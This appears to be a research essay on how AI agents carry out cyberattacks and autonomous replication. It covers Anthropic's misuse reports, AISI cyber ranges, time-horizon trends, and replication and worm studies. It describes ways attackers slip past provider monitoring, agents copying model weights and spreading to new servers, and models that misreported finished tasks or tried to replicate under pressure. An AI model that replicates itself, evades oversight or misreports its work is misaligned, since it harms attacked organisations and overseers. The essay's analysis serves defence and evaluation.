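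Outside experts were divided when Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others compared AI to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades without making attackers much more capable.

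The campaign's results were also modest. It targeted about 30 organisations and got into "a handful", which SC Media, a trade publication, put at roughly 10% to 17%. The AI might have been poor, or the defences good. Nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI, so the success rate is weak evidence of how much AI helped.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, played down the campaign's autonomy in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hardest part was building the harness, which people did. People also reviewed the agents' findings before letting them attempt an attack. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

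Beaumont was right about the techniques, as the 30 catalogue entries show, but his objection is weaker than it sounds because the FortiGate attacker needed no new techniques either. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made a more damaging criticism when she pointed out that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or where the model had gone wrong. Without those details, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description of how much Claude adapted. Beaumont also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately.

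### The cases of September 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic chose to publish. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI either carried out the attack or coordinated it.

| Attacker | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, more than 20 target organisations | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | Chose each target and refined the automated routines |
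| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | In one case, did nearly all the work of copying over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unpublished flaws around the clock and surveyed foreign government networks | Built the system, used its results and took part in intrusions |
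| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Set the scope for each target |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Coordinated sub-agents that surveyed targets and reviewed code | Ran the whole campaign alone, against 42 organisations |

In several of these cases, the model seems to have done the adapting that the FortiGate attacker couldn't do. Anthropic writes that operators very often did not understand the network they were in. They gave the model a goal, and it explored the network, wrote and ran scripts, reported back, and repeated this until it finished. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

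These cases required different amounts of adaptation. Against the 30 AI companies, the attacker repeated one successful route with slight changes, which is close to the FortiGate pattern. Rebuilding malicious software until no product detects it takes repeated adjustment, but the agent gets clear feedback after each try. Models also learned quickly in the ARC-AGI-3 games when they had such feedback. Working out unfamiliar cloud systems in three hours is better evidence of adaptation, although Anthropic does not publish the failed attempts.

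Anthropic also states that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. But the hacktivist used an undocumented flaw in website software to take over at least four sites, and the Chinese-speaking group collected more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement if the flaws were new examples of familiar kinds.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Klein's point about the harness is also out of date because, according to the report, free, public harnesses now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Anyone can now download what required skilled people months ago. Even so, people still chose most of the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

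Other companies have since described similar attacks. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first intrusion that AI ran from start to finish. The system watched for new security fixes, inferred which flaw each one repaired, and attacked organisations that hadn't yet installed the fix. A published fix reveals a lot about the flaw, so this is easier than finding a flaw from nothing, but the system still had to work out an attack that the fix didn't spell out. Until then, Google had mostly seen attackers use AI to speed up work that people directed.

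Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) recounts Microsoft's analysis of a break-in at an internet provider. When the intruders' software couldn't connect directly to the outside, it set up another route through a neighbouring server within minutes. After another attempt failed, it changed two settings and tried again. Both responses are standard, and the harness has a built-in function for retrying with different settings, so the adaptation is fairly slight, though still more than the FortiGate attacker managed. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft does not call the intrusion fully autonomous but has seen the same patterns in seven other intrusions.

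### Why 6.5% and "a majority" can both be right

The two Anthropic reports cover different kinds of samples, so together they don't show a trend. In the first, 6.5% of several hundred accounts used AI for lateral movement in the year to March 2026. In the second, AI was running most operations by September, but the report describes a small number of cases that Anthropic picked for being notable and novel, and which it says "aren't typical misuse".

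Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, of which 65 used the model inside a victim's network. If its staff write up the ten most striking cases, all ten could easily come from those 65. Readers would see AI running every attack described, even though the attackers' habits hadn't changed. The two reports also cover periods that overlap by about four months, and they measure different things, since AI can carry out an attack without any lateral movement.

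The change within the 832-account study is a better guide, because the same team scored both halves of the year. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Requests for help with building tools fell by 12% and with phishing by 8.6%, while requests for help with looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and with automated data theft by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Some of the rise is probably real, because the techniques that became more common are mostly ones attackers use once they are inside a network. But the shift in techniques is small, and lateral movement stayed rare throughout.

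Both reports also cover only the people Anthropic caught using Claude. Because detection looks for recognisable techniques, the study may undercount attackers whose individual requests look ordinary. Restricting it to accounts with detailed records probably biases it in the other direction, towards busy and serious users. Cautious attackers may also avoid a closely watched American service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in GTG-1002's place she would have built something in-house, and that she suspected the group wanted people to notice.

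Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Outsiders therefore can't tell how unusual its cases are. Martin also quotes David Agranovich, a security specialist at Google, who warned that companies will stop publishing such findings unless governments encourage or require them to. A provider may report no misuse because there is very little or because it hasn't looked for it.

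### What a provider can see

The simplest safeguard checks each request separately. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. For work that defenders also need, security professionals go through a programme where they first prove who they are.

Such a filter suits the largest group in the study, the 69% who wanted tools before an attack, because requests for malicious software are often easy to recognize. It could also have hindered the FortiGate attacker, who had little skill and relied on the models for nearly everything. But it stops helping once an attacker can use an unfiltered model instead.

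It works much less well against a campaign like GTG-1002, where each task that reached Claude looked legitimate on its own. Requests for common techniques don't help identify dangerous users either, because the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts made them about equally often.

Whole sequences of actions reveal more than single actions do. GTG-1002's agents sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, and this sustained activity eventually gave the campaign away. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect long chains of unsupervised steps and points where the model itself decides where to go next. MITRE ATT&CK lists individual techniques and has no entry for such behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE. The new signals come closer to detecting adaptation because they depend on how one action leads to another.

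An honest security tester's agent produces almost the same sequences. If 100 out of 100,000 long security sessions were attacks, a detector that caught 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest sessions would raise 1,089 alarms, of which only 90, about one in twelve, would be real. Investigators can check a thousand sessions, but a provider that automatically blocked every flagged session would mostly be blocking defenders. Knowing who the user is therefore matters as much as having a better detector.

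Attackers can get around that too. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and charge the cost to its account. Anthropic received the requests mixed in with the normal traffic of the keys' owners, and they appeared to come from those owners. A provider might notice a retailer's account suddenly being used to explore other companies' networks, but it would have more trouble if the account belonged to a security firm, whose normal work can include this.

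Neither kind of monitoring covers what happens outside a provider's own service. The FortiGate attacker divided the work between at least two services, so each provider saw only part of it. According to an FBI alert quoted by Decipher, Chinese models were the most common in attackers' copies of one popular attack harness, so American companies can't see most of that activity. No provider keeps logs of an open-weight model running on a private machine. Providers also can't see what an attacker does by hand after getting a finished script from the model.

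The victim's own network is the only place where an attack has to show up, whichever model is behind it. The FortiGate attacker used tools that security staff also use, so finding one of them doesn't prove an attack. AWS therefore advises defenders to look for odd behaviour, such as unusual remote logins. Today's agents do leave traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked autonomous agents that used standard tools but behaved distinctively, and Otto reports that the automated systems Google studied gave up stealth for speed. But speed is also a problem for defenders. At the internet provider, the intruders were querying subscriber records within seven minutes of their first known command, before most security teams would have read the alert.

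## Cyber ranges: known techniques in an unfamiliar network

The FortiGate campaign did not show whether the models could have found another way in when the attacker's plan failed. Testers can study this by building a network, giving a model a goal and leaving it to work alone. Much of the public evidence from such tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023.

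### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag tasks. A tester hides a "flag", usually a short piece of text, behind a weakness in a computer system, and the model must find the weakness and retrieve the flag. Each task tests one skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest, called expert tasks, usually require at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

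People have competed at such puzzles for decades and published many of their solutions, so recall can help a model a great deal. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, leaves more for the model to work out. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Every technique the agent needs may be in a textbook, but it has to find out which machine holds a useful password and where that password works.

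A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The table shows the results from spring 2026. The later ones come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None |
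| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each model had only ten runs, so small differences in their scores mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes for GPT-5.5 rather than three. In the early Cooling Tower runs, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

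XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts examine Mythos Preview and found signs that the model relied on what it learned during the task. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that taking away the running system hurt the model's performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A model that only matched code against remembered flaws should have been hurt more by losing the code. However, XBOW was testing the search for flaws, not movement through a network.

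### Why repairing mistakes matters so much

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and one failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing a chain is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

**chance of finishing = (success per step)^(number of steps)**

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes all 32 in 0.95³², or 19%, of its runs. If it notices and repairs four in five of its failures, its failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and it finishes 0.99³², or 72%, of its runs.

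| Failures the agent repairs | Success on one step | Success on 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19% |
| Two in five | 97% | 38% |
| Four in five | 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the success rate over the whole chain, though a test of single skills would barely show the difference. The middle row could describe an agent that notices only half of its failures and repairs four in five of the ones it notices. An agent can't repair a failure that it has recorded as a success, and Claude sometimes recorded failures this way in the GTG-1002 campaign.

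Some repairs need little adaptation, such as running a command again with a different setting. Others require the agent to work out why a familiar technique failed on a particular machine. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so a high completion rate shows that the agent recovers well but not which kind of repair it relied on.

The calculation also assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The results for The Last Ones suggest that this is only roughly true. Finishing three runs in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step. If every step were equally hard, an agent with that rate would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Most runs probably got through the early steps easily and then stopped at a few difficult ones.

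A single hard step can largely determine how often an agent finishes. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 30% of the time at one other, it will finish about 22% of its runs. Making the 31 easier steps perfect would raise that only to 30%. To do better than that, the agent has to improve at the hard step or find a way around it, and known procedures often don't cover the way around.

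An observer can't easily tell which ability a stalled agent lacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### When an expert supplies the plan

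Giving the agent the plan is one way to separate those two explanations. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had agents move between machines in an isolated office network. Some agents worked entirely on their own, some wrote a plan first, and some followed an expert's task list. A model judged whether each task succeeded, and the researchers checked every verdict from the expert-list runs against the logs.

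The agents with the expert's list completed more tasks than the others, so part of the difficulty was deciding what to do and in what order. But agents in all three groups failed often. They got commands wrong, lost track of what they had already done and repeatedly mishandled credentials. If knowing the procedure were enough, the list should have prevented most of these failures. The unstable test network caused some of the failures, and Mamun and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

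Agents like these therefore do better with a skilled operator, though the results don't set a lasting limit on what agents can do alone. By autumn 2026, the best models could navigate a harder network on their own.

### A range with no planted route

One weakness of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as tests of adaptation is that AISI built in a route for the model to find. Planted flaws can be much easier to find than real ones. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, nearly every model did almost perfectly on a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large piece of production software, which they hadn't seen before, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Models can sometimes find real flaws, and organisations using Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of serious ones within weeks. But a model's success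 against planted flaws is a poor guide to its success against real ones.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

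| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the "five hours" reported in headlines and cost about $50. AISI published no time for a human attacker. The five months that some reports contrasted with this run was the time AISI had spent building the range.

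This is strong evidence of adaptation. AISI wrote that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency is also evidence of adaptation. Even a true success rate of 80% over a chain of 32 equally hard steps would require it to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time.

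It is less clear whether the models invented anything. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest category, and AISI thinks the results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. But a strategy can be novel because it combines known techniques in an order that suits one network, which would be adaptation rather than invention.

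GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored highly on tests of separate skills, which gave little indication of how differently they would perform on Zero Energy. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, although AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

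### Missing defenders and neglected networks

AISI's first two ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agent also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

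Zero Energy addressed some of these objections. It had automated security controls and followed many standard defensive practices, but it had no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network, so the result is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately.

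AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use and kept the models off the internet. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) acknowledges that agents in an earlier evaluation had used the internet to act against real systems. An attacker's agent could go online to look up documentation or download tools, so in this respect the test was harder than a real attack.

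The missing security team is the most important of these gaps, because each failed experiment could alert somebody. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this skill had hardly improved while others had. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports attacker success between 0% and 55% when a defender closes routes and changes rules during an attack. That range is too wide to support a firm estimate, and the company has an interest in the result because it promotes its own automated defence software.

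CSIS argues that testers cannot safely reproduce classified networks or real crises in full, and that they should not try to, given the recent failures of containment. It recommends that testers publish the limits of an evaluation along with its score.

But many real targets are weakly defended too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. In early November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

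Careful organisations have gaps too. AISI used AI models to search a test copy of its own research platform for mistakes in the settings, and it found and fixed several real ones. The setup error in Zero Energy slipped into a network that specialists had spent five months securing.

Defenders also may not be able to respond with their own AI at the same speed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The Last Ones is therefore a fair model of some real targets, but a poor model of a power company with a good security team. The FortiGate attacker failed against better-protected systems, and only tests with live defenders could show how much better today's models would do against them.

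### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI based this estimate on its short, self-contained tasks rather than its ranges, because two ranges were too few to show a trend.

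In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, the length of task would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second, so a forecast depends heavily on which rate is right.

The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed from the data. Other groups' figures are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's measurements of software tasks, and Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

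Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say whether their results were a single jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its test had almost no tasks hard enough to measure the models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. These tasks can't distinguish a model that can handle 12 hours of expert work from one that can handle 12 weeks, since both would score 100%.

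When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is a fortieth of what it allows on a range. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit also keeps old and new models comparable, but the resulting time horizon understates what an attacker using more tokens could do.

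Forecasters who treat the longest task in a saturated test as the limit of a model's ability will predict progress that is too slow. Extrapolating from the latest jump may lead them to predict progress that is too fast, because a test can't reveal a slowdown when scores are already near the maximum. AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times in 2026, so its errors have been underestimates.

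Harder tests don't stay useful for long. AISI expected Zero Energy to challenge models for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than the 4.7 months in which AISI had estimated task lengths double.

Counting only completed runs also makes steady progress look sudden. If a run has 32 independent steps, an agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from finishing 3% of its runs to 72%. Something like this may explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters would anticipate such jumps sooner if they tracked how often agents fail at individual steps and how often they recover.

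These abilities also spread to open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on single tasks, but on the ranges it only matched one almost seven months older. This fits the guess that recall spreads faster than adaptation, but the difference is only about three months, and AISI regards the range comparison as weaker evidence. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

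## Autonomous replication: from copying files to surviving on unfamiliar machines

An AI agent that replicates has to keep its copies running on each new machine, whereas an attacker who breaks into a network can finish in a day and leave.

METR's term "autonomous replication and adaptation" makes adaptation part of the threat. According to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

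- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another

Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer out of the definition so that the threshold would still be useful if somebody stole or leaked the weights. That choice looks even better now that strong open-weight models are available.

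Replication isn't a catastrophe in itself, but the worry is that nobody could then say what the system is unable to do. Most safety tests measure what one copy can do in a few hours, but thousands of copies running for years could buy more computing power, improve their own harness or train successors. At that scale, even ordinary ransomware or blackmail could do enormous damage, and switching off one copy would leave the rest running. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement from April 2025 puts the possible harm anywhere from a minor annoyance, like an especially malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of a permanent loss of human control.

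In 2023, AI agents were far from being able to replicate autonomously. METR tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks that it considered easier than replication, such as setting up a small open model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties. In one run, an agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target, and based its later work on that mistake.

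### Which parts are already written down

Some parts of replication are ordinary engineering, while others have no manual.

| Part of the task | What documentation covers | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model to another machine and starting it | Nearly everything, since engineers do this daily and publish instructions | Why the installation fails on this particular machine |
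| Obtaining money or computing power | How ordinary services work | What to do when a service refuses or closes the account |
| Running for months | General advice on reliable servers | How to deal with faults that nobody foresaw |
| Responding to people who try to remove it | Little that stays valid for long | Nearly everything |

Unlike the obstacles in the first row, such as missing software, those in the last row can change in response to the agent. A fraud team that notices the agent can change its checks, so a method that worked before may stop working.

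### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate themselves, although OpenAI and Google had recently found little risk of this in their own models. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each. A trial succeeded if the system created a separate, working copy of itself on a machine it had access to. Eleven systems managed this. Larger models succeeded more often, from 10% of trials for one with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

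The Fudan team and the companies disagree largely because they tested different things. OpenAI and Google gave their models separate tasks related to replication, and the models could do only a few of the key ones. The Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself from start to finish, but on a machine it was allowed to use. Copying under those conditions is the best-documented part of the problem.

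Even this part took some adaptation. Pan and colleagues gave the systems no procedure to follow, and most began by exploring the machine to find out how their own software worked. In a harder version, some attempts succeeded even though the new machine lacked some of the necessary software, had restricted network access or had too little disk space. System administrators routinely meet these problems, so the fixes are well known, but the systems had to work out which fix they needed. They also did things nobody had asked for, such as killing other programs that got in the way.

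The team chose models with downloadable weights because an agent that relies on a company's online service can't make an independent copy of itself. The copy would stop working if the company shut that service down.

### What models passed and failed in RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench* takes a broader approach, dividing replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and AISI tested five leading models on them in early 2025.

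The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, write self-spreading programs, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the kind of identity checks banks use, extract weights with stronger protection, and set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replication but were improving rapidly.

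The 50% figure is easy to misread because the score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, then:

**pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

A model reaches 50% with a *p* of only 6.7%. This measure is sensible if the agent can fail nine times without consequences, but much less informative if a failure gets its account closed or alerts somebody. An agent that had to get through four such steps in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 tries.

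Later models did much better by that standard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four in 13% of its tries.

Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at replicating onto new machines and staying there, although copying a model is better documented than raising money. This is probably because AISI simplified the tasks and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors. AISI found that models excelled when an interface was well defined, and a simulated website presents a clear form to fill in. The score therefore provides little evidence of how models would cope with a fraud team that reacts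 to them.

AISI cautions that a model might pass all the component tasks and still fail to put them together, though a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate. Evaluators also need to check failures, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, while others claimed to have finished a task without having done anything.

### Palisade's test: from 6% to 81%

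In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested several parts of autonomous replication together. It told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. The table shows how many runs of three successive Claude models completed each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

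| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the model's weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered a request | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

The oldest model had already broken in every time, so all of the improvement came after the break-in, in the part for which engineers have published instructions, although headlines about the result focused on hacking. Documentation evidently wasn't enough for Opus 4. It may have been unable to work out why an installation had failed, or it may have lost track during a long job. Air and colleagues attributed most of the late failures among the study's open-weight models to agents running out of context or file transfers timing out. Similarly, in ARC-AGI-3,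 better memory settings brought out an ability that the models already had.

OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse, or 33%. It refused another 46 runs, and including those lowers its success rate to 15%. The 33% figure better measures what the model can do, while the 15% figure is closer to what somebody would have got from it with the same instructions.

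Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents copy an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than themselves, because these agents run on their developers' computers and have no access to their own weights. If Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new machine runs a weaker model, and any further copies depend on what that model can do. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one. Air and colleagues reasonably use it to estimate what open-weight models will achieve once they catch up. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, also an open-weight model, had already matched GPT-5.4's 33% while running on a single graphics processor.

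Qwen3.5-122B copied itself to the first server in 19% of its runs. Copies it had set up then copied themselves to a second server in 9% of runs, and the next generation reached a third in 6%. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain. Starting in Canada with a single instruction, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes. It had to find a different kind of flaw each time. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

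### How far the planted targets limit the result

Palisade built the servers to be broken into. Each had one simple, common flaw, had no defensive software, and stored login details where a real web application rarely would. The instructions also named the target. These servers were clearly easy targets, since Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of these runs but completed none of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

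The copy also needs hardware that can run it. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two expensive graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI running wild on its own. This is a fair criticism of the more dramatic readings of the study, but it doesn't contradict the study itself, which treats the deliberate release of a worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) as one of its two main threats. The important difference between the two scenarios is who has to adapt. An agent acting alone would have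 to find its own targets and pay for whatever it couldn't steal. A criminal could supply a list of targets and some money, and release a new version when defenders blocked the old one, leaving the agent only the tasks that agents already do fairly well.

Palisade also told its agents to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try without instructions. The evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running, but also report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

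### A worm that chooses a new attack for each machine

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, could not spread to machines whose owners had fixed the flaws it relied on. In June 2026, researchers led from the University of Toronto described an experimental worm that used an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it reached (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The model ran on computers the worm had already taken over, so no AI company could have cut it off.

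They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common, real-world weaknesses. The machines included servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies ran to seven generations.

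This is better evidence of adaptation than Palisade's test because the worm wasn't told in advance how the network was laid out or which weaknesses each machine had. One set of instructions had to work on many different systems for a week. But the researchers had again planted the weaknesses, which were of familiar kinds.

Three of the flaws that the worm exploited became public in 2026, after the model's training cutoff, so exploiting them took more than recall. The model read the public security notices while it was running and turned them into working attacks. How much adaptation this took depends on how much detail each notice included about exploiting the flaw.

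Guan and colleagues explain results like this by separating what a model knows, what information it receives while it works, and how well it decides what to do. In a language model, the knowledge is in the weights, and the information arrives in the context. Similarly, a mechanic repairing a washing machine may remember a sensor from other machines, or may never have seen it and get the same facts from a data sheet. Either way, the mechanic still has to decide what to test next.

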